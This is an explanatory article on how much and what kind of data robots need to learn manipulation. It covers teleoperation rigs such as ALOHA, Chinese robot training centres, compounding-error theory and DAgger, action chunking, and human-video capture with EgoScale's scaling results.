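Reading is much faster than doing or writing. "Beat the eggs until smooth" takes a little over a second to read and about a minute to carry out. If a web page is a demonstration by the person who wrote it, the fair comparison for an hour of recorded whisking is an hour of writing. At 20 words a minute (a guess, and probably a generous one for anything that needed thought), the 12.5 trillion words took about 1.2 million years to write. On this measure, Goldberg's estimate, which is based on reading time, makes the gap look twelve times smaller than it is.

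The shortage disappears if data is counted in bytes instead of hours. But this doesn't mean robots have enough data, because most of the bytes in a video describe the worktop and the wall behind it. An hour of reading covers about 14,000 words, or some 85 kilobytes of plain text. An hour of compressed video at 5 megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, around 26,000 times as much. At that ratio, 34,000 hours of video would match all of Goldberg's text, and several groups collected more than that long ago.

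Some comparisons don't use a common unit. Live in the Future compares 13 trillion tokens with a guess of 10 million robot episodes and reports a ratio of 1.3 million to one. That ratio means very little, because a single episode contains hundreds or thousands of recorded movements.

Repetition makes robot datasets look larger than they are. Peng Pai, a co-founder of the Chinese robotics company Coowa, gave an example from driving in 虎嗅's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a record of an industry panel. A model may learn almost nothing from a hundred kilometres on an ordinary, nearly empty road at midday, and more from a single plastic bag at a busy market junction, because laser sensors and cameras can give conflicting readings about whether the bag is an obstacle. Ambi's 22 years of package-sorting data are valuable to a company that sorts packages, but they include no cooking. Text is repetitive too,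 though probably less so than video of the same kitchen at thirty frames a second.

### An estimate in robot-years

Chris Paxton, co-host of the RoboPapers podcast, tries to allow for this repetition in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He measures data in robot-years, where one robot-year is one robot working for a year.

1. The target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount of text behind Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023.
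2. A robot records ten frames a second. Because each frame looks so much like the last, Paxton credits it with only one useful token.
3. A robot running day and night would then produce about 316 million useful tokens a year, and would need some 6,300 years to reach the target. (Paxton writes 6,377, a small slip for 6,338.)
4. No robot does something useful every second of the day, so Paxton multiplies by ten and rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.

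This is close to Goldberg's 100,000 years, but mostly by coincidence. Paxton aims for about an eighth as much text, and his robot produces useful tokens about twice as fast as Goldberg's reader reads them. Without the last step, his estimate would be about a sixteenth of Goldberg's.

Paxton is much more optimistic about closing the gap. A thousand robots would need 70 years to close it with their own data. He then assumes that every robot-year comes with ten years of simulated data and ten of human video, and divides by ten for each to get 0.7 years. Dividing twice is right only if the two kinds of data multiply each other's value, and Paxton warns that they may not "stack". If they only add up, each robot-year brings 21 years of data and closing the gap would take 3.3 years, which is still not long for what he expects would be a billion-dollar project.

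The least certain part of the estimate is the assumption of one useful token per frame. Models typically break an image into hundreds of tokens, and Paxton says he may be wrong to treat nearly all of them as useless. If 100 tokens per frame were useful, the 6,300 years in the third step would fall to 63.

### How much would be enough

All these calculations base their target on the amount of data used to train language models, and nobody knows whether robots need the same amount. Goldberg expects them to need much more. Peng said that many of the industry's targets, which range from 100,000 to 100 million hours, are converted from token counts, and that nobody can check them because nobody has collected that much data. BrainCo's target of 10 million hours may also have been converted this way.

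Experiments with different amounts of data give some idea of how large the shortage is. NVIDIA found that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of egocentric video more than doubled the average share of a task that its robots completed. Dyna trained one model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports overall scores of 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks, after some additional training on robot data.

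That is an average gain of 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in hours of video. If the trend held, 10 million hours would bring the score to about 64%, and Goldberg's 876 million hours would bring it to about 85%. Four data points are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, and individual tasks can differ from the average. Success at turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% through the first three sizes, with no sign that more video would help, then jumped to 90% at a million hours.

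## Demonstrations given by remote control

Dyna's models trained on up to a million hours of human video but still needed some robot data before they could attempt the test tasks. Much of this data comes from teleoperation. Potter points out that teleoperation produces recordings that closely match the movements the robot can make.

### Leader arms and headsets

For *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao, Kumar and colleagues built ALOHA, a well-known rig with two pairs of off-the-shelf arms at a table. In each pair, a larger follower arm copies a smaller leader arm joint by joint, so if the operator bends the leader's elbow by ten degrees, the follower's elbow bends by ten degrees too.

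An operator using a virtual reality headset usually holds a controller in each hand. The system tracks the controllers and calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's grippers in the corresponding places. The calculation tends to fail near certain poses, such as when the arm is almost straight and a small hand movement would need a very large joint movement. Fine work often takes ALOHA's six-jointed arms close to such poses, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues chose leader arms. They also noticed that operators did better on precise tasks with leader arms than with a controller. A leader arm's weight stops people from moving too fast, and the arm damps small tremors.

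Operators mostly feel the weight of the leader arms, because the follower arms send no forces back. Someone pushing a battery into a remote control can't feel the spring and has to watch for the battery to move. The researchers made fingers for the followers that operators can see past, and used rubber bands to carry some of the leaders' weight so that people could work for more than half an hour at a time. The arms are accurate only to 5–8 millimetres, but operators still threaded zip ties and pressed memory modules into a motherboard, presumably because they could see gaps and keep correcting for them.

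GELLO, which Philipp Wu and colleagues at UC Berkeley introduced later in 2023, extends the idea to other robots. Its leader is a small 3D-printed copy of the robot arm a laboratory already owns, with the joints in the same order. Each kind of robot needs its own leader, whereas one headset can control many kinds once the software is in place.

### What the computer records

Fifty times a second, ALOHA saves images from four cameras, the 14 joint and gripper positions of the follower arms, and the 14 positions of the leader arms. Zhao and colleagues use the leaders' positions as the action label, even though the follower arms do the task.

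The policy is trained on the leader's position rather than the follower's because the leader's position contains some information about force, even though the operator can't feel the object and the rig has no touch sensors. Suppose the operator closes the gripper on a battery 14 millimetres thick. The follower's fingers stop at 14 millimetres, but the operator keeps squeezing until the leader's grip corresponds to 10. The follower's motors push harder the further they are from their target, so the 4-millimetre gap produces a firm grip. A policy trained on the follower's position would learn to close to 14 millimetres and would barely hold the battery.

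Some newer rigs measure force directly. The humanoid robots at a large training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district have three cameras, on the head and hands, and joint-angle and force sensors, according to a Global Times report republished by Sputnik as *Inside Beijing’s Shijingshan Robot Training Center, a New Service Sector Takes Off* (2026). The centre's third phase collects touch data for tasks such as plugging in a USB connector, where the robot has to learn how hard to push.

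### Why an hour of work gives less than an hour of data

On ALOHA, each episode, or attempt at a task, took 8 to 14 seconds. When the task was putting a battery into a remote control, someone then had to take the battery out, put both back on the table in slightly different positions, and start again. Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 episodes for most tasks and 100 for threading a Velcro cable tie. This produced 10 to 20 minutes of data per task but took 30 to 60 minutes because of resets and operators' mistakes. So only about a third of the session became data, even with short tasks at a single table.

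Resets also give the operator a chance to add variety. *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) describes trainers at Shijingshan changing the lighting, putting an obstacle in front of a cup or swapping its contents. Without such changes, a policy may learn to reach for where the cup always stood.

Staff then check and clean the recordings and label them with the task. A second Beijing centre puts its data through several rounds of cleaning, labelling and quality checks, according to Beijing Daily's *北京“数据超级工厂”助机器人理解世界* (2026). Cleaning can also mean discarding part of a good episode. In *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025), researchers using a modified ALOHA recorded at 50 frames a second but trained on only 25, because tiny variations in the joint values sometimes made the policy's movements unstable. Their operators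 moved slowly to improve data quality, but a policy that copies slow demonstrations will be slow too.

As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training. The controls are clumsy, so people hesitate. During a pause, every frame pairs the same view with a label that amounts to "stay where you are". A policy that predicts one movement from the current view alone can then learn to stay there indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues saw robots do this with several older methods.

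Even successful demonstrations differ in ways that make them harder to learn from. A person passing a cube from one robot arm to the other, for example, doesn't hand it over at quite the same point each time. In simulation, the researchers trained one policy on 50 successful demonstrations by a scripted program, and another of the same kind on 50 by a person. The policy trained on the program's demonstrations succeeded at passing the cube 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the one trained on the person's. For inserting a peg into a socket, the success rates were 32% and 20%.

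Failed attempts can also be useful if the developer handles them properly. Wang Qiang, who directs the technical side of the Shijingshan centre for the robot maker Leju, told Hou that recordings of a robot dropping a cup are vital because robots must also learn what is wrong. But plain behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy every action in the recordings, including dropping the cup. To avoid this, the developer has to label the attempt as a failure, or cut the mistake and keep the recovery.

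### From office kitchens to unfamiliar homes

The table lists the main teleoperated collections and what robots could do with them. The rows from before 2025 are now historical, and even the last row is over a year and a half old.

| Date | Project | Robots and recordings | What the policies could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | RT-1, Google | 13 one-armed mobile robots, about 130,000 episodes over 17 months | Move objects and open drawers in office kitchens, with 97% success on familiar instructions |
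| April 2023 | ALOHA | One pair of arms, 50 to 100 episodes per task | One task per policy, from threading a cable tie (20% success) to slotting in a battery (96%) |
| October 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | 22 kinds of robot, over 1 million episodes pooled from existing datasets | Several laboratories' robots did better with the pooled data than with their own data alone |
| March 2024 | DROID | The same model of arm at 13 institutions, 76,000 episodes in 564 scenes | Simple table-top tasks, with better results in unfamiliar settings |
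| October 2024 | $\pi_0$, Physical Intelligence | 7 robot set-ups, over 10,000 hours | Fold laundry, clear tables and assemble boxes |
| April 2025 | $\pi_{0.5}$, Physical Intelligence | About 400 hours of mobile robots in about 100 homes, plus data from other robots and the web | Tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from the training data |

Google trained RT-1 as a single policy on hundreds of simple tasks, while Zhao and colleagues used ALOHA to train a separate policy for each difficult task. When Zhao's team tried RT-1's design on their own demonstrations, it never opened a ziploc bag or slotted in a battery, which their own method did in 88% and 96% of attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to RT-1, since Google designed it to learn from far more than 50 demonstrations.

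Open X-Embodiment pools data from 22 kinds of robot, but *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that four of them account for over 85% of its real recordings. It also reports that policies trained on the pool usually need further training before they work on a new robot, even one that looks or moves much like those in the data. Most of the recordings from one of those four, an arm made by Kuka, came from robots practising grasps by themselves rather than from teleoperation. DROID used a single model of arm but varied the surroundings. Its 76,000 episodes average about 17 seconds each.

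Laundry was a big step up from these short episodes. $\pi_0$ took crumpled clothes out of a bin, flattened and folded them, and stacked them. Its longest tasks took 5 to 20 minutes, with many chances for something to go wrong. The robots worked in places they had trained in, or similar ones. $\pi_{0.5}$ put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence used little data from mobile robots doing housework to train it. In the first phase, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including robots fixed in one place and material from the web.

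### Training centres in China

Much teleoperation is moving to purpose-built sites. China had opened more than 70 by the end of June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction, according to People's Daily Online's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). In June the authorities told each province to pick at least 20 priority settings for robot training.

The Shijingshan training centre, which Leju runs with the district government, is the best documented. It opened in autumn 2025 with full-scale copies of factories, homes and other workplaces. Hou counted nearly 200 trainers and 100 humanoid robots, each 1.66 metres tall. A trainer wears a headset, holds the controls and moves slowly while the robot copies the movements. One 22-year-old trainer was teaching a robot to clear a table by opening its gripper, picking up fruit and putting it in a box. New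 trainers can work alone after a day or two but take about a month to become fully proficient.

*The bottleneck behind humanoid robots isn't hardware* (2026), a blog post that cites the newspaper People's Daily, reports that each robot yields about four hours of data a day. The post adds that 100 robots can complete at least 12,000 two-minute tasks a day, which is the same rate, since 12,000 such tasks take 400 hours. If all the trainers work every day, each produces about two hours of data a day.

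Other centres report similar figures per robot. People's Daily Online's *In pics* (2026) covers a site in Cixi, Zhejiang province, with robots set up for local industries such as textiles and home appliances. Yicai Global's *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks* describes an earlier stage of the Beijing centre, run by the developer X-Humanoid, with several rounds of checks. The last column assumes 250 working days a year where the source gives only a yearly total.

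| Site | Robots | Stated output | Hours per robot per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shijingshan | 100 | 400 hours a day | 4 |
| X-Humanoid, early report | over 120 | 400 hours a day | 3.3 |
| X-Humanoid, September 2026 | over 150 | 180,000 hours a year | 4.8 |
| Cixi | 40 | over 30,000 hours a year | 3 |

These are the operators' own figures, mostly from Chinese state media, and they mostly describe capacity rather than output. After almost a year, X-Humanoid's centre had delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside customers, about a sixth of its stated yearly capacity. But it may have spent much of that year adding robots, and it keeps some of the data for its own use. Still, at 400 hours a day, Shijingshan would need only 25 days to match the 10,000 hours used to train $\pi_0$.

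Counts of "pieces of data" are harder to use. Sing Tao Daily's *直擊北京全國最大機械人訓練場* (2026) puts Shijingshan's output at nearly 20 million pieces a year, over four times what 12,000 tasks a day would yield. Each task may contain several pieces, such as a reach, a grasp and a release. The article also mentions "hundreds" of robots, so it may describe a larger site than Hou did. A centre in Wuhan reports more than 20,000 usable pieces a day from 40 trainers, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is about one a minute per trainer over an eight-hour day, so the pieces must be short.

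Building more centres would not close Goldberg's gap soon. If 70 sites each recorded 400 hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 7 million hours a year and take 125 years to reach his 876 million. Many sites are probably smaller than Shijingshan.

### Why copying good runs is not enough

The theory that a cloned policy's shortfall can grow with the square of a task's length goes back to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who gave this bound in 2010:

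$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

- $J$ is the expected cost of a whole run, where each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible).
- $T$ is the number of steps in the task.
- $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into.

The bound contains $T^2$ because one mistake can lead to errors at every later step. At each of the $T$ steps, the learner has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake. After that it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, such as a towel hanging from one corner. Training doesn't guarantee how it will behave there, so the bound assumes that every remaining step goes wrong. With $T$ chances to make a mistake and up to $T$ steps lost each time, the extra cost is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. If each mistake affected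 only one step, the extra cost would be about $T\varepsilon$.

For a worked example, take a robot that makes 50 movements a second and has a 0.01% chance per step of an error it doesn't recover from. A 30-second task has 1,500 steps and a five-minute task has 15,000, so the chances of finishing are

$$0.9999^{1{,}500} \approx 86\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9999^{15{,}000} \approx 22\%$$

If every step after the error counts as lost, the robot loses an average of about 107 steps, or two seconds, in the short task and about 7,200 steps, or nearly two and a half minutes, in the long one. Making the task ten times longer increases the loss 67 times. The bound allows losses of up to 225 steps in the short task and 22,500 in the long one. The long task has fewer than 22,500 steps, so the bound doesn't limit the loss there. To finish the long task 86% of the time, the robot would need to cut its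 error rate to 0.001% per step.

The example assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, that one unrecovered error ruins the task, and that nobody intervenes.

Equal risk is the least realistic assumption. ALOHA's policy for threading a Velcro tie lifted the tie in 92% of attempts, but only 40% of attempts got past the next step, in which the second gripper grasps the tie in mid-air, and 20% ended with the tie through the loop. In the shoe task, the robot failed only while pushing the shoe onto a mannequin's foot, never in the later steps of supporting and fastening it. So the number of delicate moments probably matters more than the number of seconds. A long task with few such moments, such as carrying laundry across a room, could be less likely to fail than a short task made up entirely of them.

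In the same example, a robot that recovers from nine out of ten errors can make errors ten times as often and still do equally well.

### Recording corrections

A robot can learn to recover if somebody shows it how, starting from the situations it gets itself into. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in 2011:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
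2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what they would have done in each one.
4. Add those answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

The policy now trains on its own mistakes, including the towel hanging from one corner. Under suitable conditions, the number of steps lost to errors falls from $T^2\varepsilon$ to roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most steps a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the robot in the example needs two seconds, or 100 steps, to recover from an error. In a five-minute task it makes 1.5 errors on average and loses about 150 steps, compared with 7,200 when it can't recover.

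The third step is awkward with teleoperation. An expert can fairly easily label a still image of a road with "steer left", but will find it hard to move a leader arm naturally when the robot doesn't respond. Zhao and colleagues call this labelling time-consuming and unnatural, and did not use it for ALOHA.

In a common variant, the operator watches the robot work and takes control when it is about to fail, so the computer records a correction from the moment the robot needed one. This suits teleoperation better, but it requires a working policy, a robot and an attentive person at the same time. With leader arms, the leader must also match the follower's pose when the person takes over, or the robot will jump. Developers increasingly combine these corrections with the robot's own practice.

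Another option is to disturb the robot during the original demonstrations, so that the operator has to keep correcting it. This adds many recoveries to the data without requiring a trained policy. But a random nudge while someone is threading a cable tie can ruin the attempt, so Zhao and colleagues avoided this method.

### Predicting movements in chunks

They reduced the number of decisions instead. Their policy predicts the next $k$ movements together, in an action chunk, which the robot can carry out before looking again. If $k$ is 100, a 30-second task with 1,500 movements has only 15 points at which the policy has to react to a situation its earlier movements led to.

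The researchers tested the effect of predicting movements in chunks on two simulated tasks, with demonstrations from both people and programs. The average success rate was 1% when the policy predicted one movement at a time and 44% when it predicted chunks of 100. It dropped slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, probably because the robot was then acting with few new observations. Chunks also improved two older methods. A chunk can contain a whole pause and the movement that follows, so the policy is less likely to get stuck.

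Predicting movements in chunks helps only if predicting a chunk is less risky than predicting the same movements one by one. In the example above, the chance of an error over 100 movements is about 1%. If each 100-movement chunk also had a 1% chance of ruining the task, the robot would still finish $0.99^{15}$, or 86%, of its attempts. The jump from 1% to 44% suggests that predicting chunks is less risky, at least for tasks like these.

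A robot that observes its surroundings only every two seconds moves jerkily and reacts late. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran the policy at every step, which gives many overlapping predictions for the same moment, and averaged them with more weight on the older ones. The robot can then respond to what it sees without abruptly changing its plan.

### Why robots suffer more than language models

Language models also build on their own output, and in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same arithmetic to argue that they would drift off course in long answers. At a 0.01% chance of a fatal error per token, an answer of 15,000 tokens would be correct only 22% of the time. Language models now write working programs of that length, probably because fatal errors are much rarer than that and because the models often repair their mistakes. A model can write that its previous step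 was wrong and try again, but a robot can't undo cracking an egg onto the counter.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) also gives a mathematical reason, which is that joint angles are continuous. A language model can produce exactly the writer's next word, but a robot's policy will practically never match the demonstrator exactly. It will be off by a hundredth or a tenth of a degree. The chance $\varepsilon$ of not matching the expert is therefore close to 1 for a robot, which makes Ross and Bagnell's bound useless.

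A robot's success depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If a gripper starts 0.1 millimetres off and the deviation grows by 1% at every step, then after ten seconds at 50 steps a second it is about 14 millimetres off, enough to miss the edge of a towel. If the deviation shrank by 1% at every step instead, it would almost disappear.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that an imitator's errors can compound even when disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrator always acts the same way and responds smoothly to small changes. In some of these systems, any equally simple imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, compared with its errors in training. For discrete choices such as words, the growth is at most polynomial. The exponential result applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, so cleverer training on the same demonstrations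 doesn't help.

The proof uses two possible worlds that a learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations alone. In each world, the demonstrator makes corrections that keep the system stable but would destabilize it in the other. To imitate well, the learner has to make corrections too, and in one of the worlds those corrections will amplify the learner's errors. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the trained policies.

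The result covers policies that choose one movement at a time in a simple way. Policies that predict chunks can avoid this result, and so can those that build movements out of random noise, as diffusion models do. In the researchers' simulation, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain behaviour cloning, and chunks reduced the drift further. Robot developers already use some of these methods. $\pi_0$, for example, combines chunks with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Developers usually justify such methods by pointing out that people do a task in several different ways, but this result suggests the methods would help even if everyone folded a towel the same way.

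Varied data also helps. Even simple behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path, so operators have good reason to include some untidy episodes. But for systems that are unstable when left alone, such as a pole balanced on a palm, expert recordings are not enough in the worst case, whatever the method, and the learner needs to practise or have someone correct it.

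These are worst cases, from systems the researchers designed to be difficult. An ordinary kitchen may be much easier, since a cup on a table stays where it is and a drawer slides along its rails. Foster and colleagues found no extra harm from longer tasks with their simulated walker, whose joints also move continuously. Simchowitz and colleagues reply that the theory behind that work assumes a kind of accuracy that a learner can't reach when the expert's movements are continuous and always the same. That objection challenges the theoretical guarantee but not the simulation result.

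## Demonstrations recorded without a robot

Every hour of teleoperation data requires a robot and an operator, and has to be recorded where the robot is. In robot-free capture, a person does the task with their own hands or a handheld tool while wearing or holding the recording equipment. They can work in a real kitchen at close to their normal speed. But the recording contains no robot commands, so developers have to derive the action labels from the person's movements, which takes more work with some devices than with others.

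### From handheld grippers to phones

Of the devices used to record demonstrations without a robot, handheld grippers are the most like one. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Cheng Chi and colleagues at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute introduced in 2024. A person squeezes a trigger to close two soft fingers around an object, while a GoPro camera with a very wide lens, mounted on the gripper, films the fingers and the space in front of them. The robot later has the same camera in the same place on its gripper, so its view looks much like the recordings. Software works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors, and uses markers on the fingers to measure how far open they are.

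UMI also makes people use methods that suit a robot. Someone using it to pick up Jang's credit card, for example, will probably push the card to the edge of the table, as a two-fingered robot should. But people can still reach around a cupboard door, or move faster than a given robot arm can, so Chi's team had to filter out movements the robot couldn't reproduce. In one test, the team recorded 1,400 demonstrations of arranging a cup and saucer in 30 places. A policy trained on them succeeded in about 70% of attempts in new places.

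Xiaomi's 100,000 hours show that handheld grippers can work on a large scale. But *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) argues that such devices encumber people and make it hard to work naturally. This matters most if the aim is to record people during an ordinary working day, since a cook, for example, is unlikely to prepare dinner with a gripper in each hand.

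Gloves and trackers let people use all their fingers. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used Manus gloves, which record the position and orientation of 25 points in each hand, and Vive trackers, which do the same for the wrists. Operators used the same equipment to teleoperate the robot, so recordings made with and without the robot describe hand movements in the same way. Gloves can also measure fingers that the camera can't see, such as those behind a jar.

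A head camera can record a demonstration without any device on the person's hands. Some headsets, such as the one Apple used for EgoDex, also track the hands, but a plain camera records only video, so software has to estimate the hand movements. Kareer and colleagues added a small camera to each of the person's wrists to imitate the cameras on their robot's arms. The wrist cameras helped with clearing a table and tidying the top of a dresser, but not with tidying a spice rack or sorting eggs.

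A phone on a headband or chest strap is usually the least like a robot. It often has a narrower view than a purpose-built camera, so the hands move out of frame more easily, and it doesn't film from the wrists. But people already own phones and can upload recordings through an app.

| Device | What it measures directly | What software has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld gripper | A view that the robot will share | The gripper's path and opening |
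| Gloves and trackers | Fingers and wrists | How a robot hand would make the same movement |
| Headset with hand tracking | Video, plus its own estimate of the hands | How a robot hand would make the same movement |
| Head camera or phone | Video, sometimes with motion-sensor readings | The camera's path, the hands and the robot's equivalent movement |

### How a clip becomes training data

Suppose a woman wearing a head camera moves a jar of cumin from the worktop to a spice rack. The video shows her hand and the jar, but the camera moves whenever she does. If she leans 10 centimetres towards the rack while moving the jar 20 centimetres in the same direction, her hand gets only 10 centimetres further from the camera. A label based on that change in distance would record half of her hand's actual movement.

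Software therefore begins by working out the camera's path. It tracks fixed features, such as the corners of the cupboard, from frame to frame and uses their changing positions in the picture to estimate how the camera moved. Engineers call this simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). It works less well when the picture is blurred, when it shows only a blank wall, or when the woman's arms fill most of it. If the estimate of the camera's rotation is off by one degree, the estimated position of a hand half a metre from the camera is off by about 9 millimetres, slightly more than the error of ALOHA's arms.

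A second program estimates the pose of her hands. Zheng and colleagues represent each hand by 21 points, including the wrist, and Kareer and colleagues use 17. The position of fingers hidden behind the jar and the hand's distance from the camera are both partly guesswork. If a hand is half a metre away, a 5% error in distance misplaces it by 2.5 centimetres. Kareer and colleagues asked people to keep their hands in view, which improves tracking but meant people weren't working quite as they normally would.

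Combining the two estimates gives the wrist's position and orientation in the room:

$$W_t = T_t H_t$$

where $H_t$ describes the wrist relative to the camera at time $t$, and $T_t$ describes the camera relative to the room. The robot will never stand in exactly this room, so the label gives the wrist's movement since the start of the action chunk:

$$\Delta W_t = W_0^{-1} W_t$$

Along a single line, the calculation is addition and subtraction. The camera starts at 0 centimetres and the wrist is 40 centimetres ahead of it, so $W_0$ is 40. After the woman leans forward, the camera is at 10 and the wrist is 50 centimetres ahead of it, so $W_t$ is 60. The label is the difference, 20 centimetres, which is how far the wrist moved.

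Using relative motion also cancels some of the errors. If the software places the wrist 2 centimetres too far away throughout the chunk, the subtraction removes the mistake. Slow drift in the camera's estimated path does little harm because a chunk is short. But an error that appears partway through, perhaps because the jar hides her thumb, remains in the label.

The next step is retargeting her finger positions to a robot hand. In a typical version, the software looks for the angles $q$ that bring points on the robot's hand as close as possible to the corresponding points $h_i$ on hers:

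$$\min_q \sum_i \lVert p_i(q) - h_i \rVert^2 \quad \text{with every joint within its limits}$$

Here $p_i(q)$ is the position of point $i$ on the robot's hand. Because the robot's fingers have different lengths from hers, the points can't all match. An error of a few millimetres in the gap between thumb and finger may not matter for a jar but would be enough to drop a playing card. Zheng and colleagues retarget to a robot hand with 22 joints. Unlike the method in *Do as I Do*, this step doesn't use a physics simulator to check whether the grip would hold.

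They tested how much this step matters by training other models with different labels. Models trained only on wrist movements did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or at the wrong height, or closing the hand too soon. Fingertip labels worked better but were unreliable, because small errors in a fingertip's position could produce implausible joint angles. Joint-angle labels gave the most consistent results.

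Kareer and colleagues work with grippers and leave out retargeting. They treat the palm, middle finger and ring finger as one rigid object and use its movement in place of the gripper's. Their human examples have no label for opening or closing the gripper, because it is hard to judge from video how open a hand is while it handles something. The policy therefore has to use only robot data to learn when to grip.

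Finally, the recordings need text labels. Kareer and colleagues divide each clip into short subtasks and describe what each arm is doing, with labels such as "pick up the spice bottle". Their policy first predicts the current subtask and then the movements for it. Training both parts of the policy on the human recordings worked better than training only one part on them. When they used the recordings only for the movement part, the subtask part kept predicting "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had done so. When they used them only for the subtask part, the robot sometimes picked up bottles that were already on the tray.

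Training on more video tends to average out random errors, but not errors that always go the same way. If the hand-tracking software consistently places the thumb too far from the forefinger, a policy trained on a million hours of its output will still learn to leave a gap.

Tools for these steps are becoming easier to get. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's announcement of its latest robotics software, describes EgoHand, an open model that reconstructs hand motion in three dimensions. EgoHand was downloaded over 40,000 times in its first two weeks. NVIDIA also released a workflow that turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations.

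### Twenty thousand hours of people at work

EgoScale, which NVIDIA published in February 2026, was one of the first large tests of whether such labels can teach a robot to use its fingers. Zheng and colleagues trained a VLA in three stages:

| Stage | Data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20,854 hours of egocentric video, with estimated wrist and finger movements |
| Mid-training | About 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of teleoperation, covering the same 344 tabletop tasks |
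| Post-training | 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each test task, or 20 for rolling up a shirt |

Most of the video in the first stage shows people in ordinary surroundings. It covers 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks, and much of it shows people doing paid work. Retail and consumer goods account for 20% of the hours, and homes for under 10%. The researchers also used EgoDex, whose hand tracking is more accurate.

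For the second stage, they gave people the same camera arrangement as the robot and recorded their hands with the gloves and trackers described above. They collected about 30 human attempts and 5 robot attempts at each task. The recordings let the model compare people and the robot doing similar things from nearly the same viewpoint.

The robot had two arms and two hands with 22 joints each. Its five test tasks were rolling up a shirt, separating a card from a deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and transferring liquid between tubes with a syringe. The researchers report that training in all three stages improved the average success rate by 54% over training only on the test tasks. The large collection of noisy human video helped more on most tasks than the small collection of matched recordings, and using both worked best.

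To measure the effect of scale, they left out the middle stage and varied the amount of human video. The average completion score rose with each increase in video, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. The scores include partial credit. A robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap three times gets 0.6 even if the cap stays on, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

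The comparison is still fairly strong evidence, because only the human video changed, and every model received the same robot demonstrations afterwards. The researchers ran about ten attempts per task with each of two training runs, and used an image of the starting scene to put the objects back in the same places. This made the comparison fairer, but the test covered a narrow range of conditions, so the results are little evidence of whether the robot could do the tasks in a different kitchen.

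### The EgoScale law

Zheng and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted human movements in 2,000 recordings that it had not trained on. They summarized the results in a formula:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln(D)$$

$L$ is the average squared error of the predicted movements. The paper defines $D$ as the number of hours of human video, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 2,980 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours.

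| Human video | Error if $D$ is in hours | Error if $D$ is in thousands of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.0033 | 0.0240 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0012 | 0.0219 |
| 4,000 hours | −0.0009 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 hours | −0.0036 | 0.0171 |
| 20,000 hours | −0.0057 | 0.0150 |

On the second reading, 0.024 is the error at 1,000 hours, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.9983, but it is based on only five amounts of data.

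Even the corrected formula can't hold indefinitely. It reaches zero at about 3 million hours, but no model could predict people's movements perfectly, since the same person might reach for a jar with either hand. Because the published numbers are rounded, the formula could reach zero anywhere from about 0.8 million to 18 million hours. Human-1M already has a million hours, so the straight line may well bend within the range of existing collections. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond their own data.

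They report that a lower prediction error went with better performance on the robot. If this held generally, developers could judge a new batch of video without running a robot. But both measures improved steadily as the researchers added data, so the two would have correlated closely even without a direct link. A better test would compare collections of the same size but different quality, to see whether a lower error still leads to better performance on the robot.

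### What one robot demonstration can do

In another experiment, the researchers gave the robot one teleoperated demonstration of folding a shirt. The model that had gone through both earlier stages scored 0.88, while models that had missed either stage failed.

"One-shot" understates the help the robot received, which also included 100 human demonstrations of the task, recorded to match its own cameras and movements. The project's website (NVIDIA, *EgoScale*, 2026) shows that the middle stage had included folding towels, so the robot already had some relevant practice. The paper describes 0.88 as a success rate, but neither 10 nor 20 attempts can give exactly 88%, so the figure probably includes credit for partly folded shirts.

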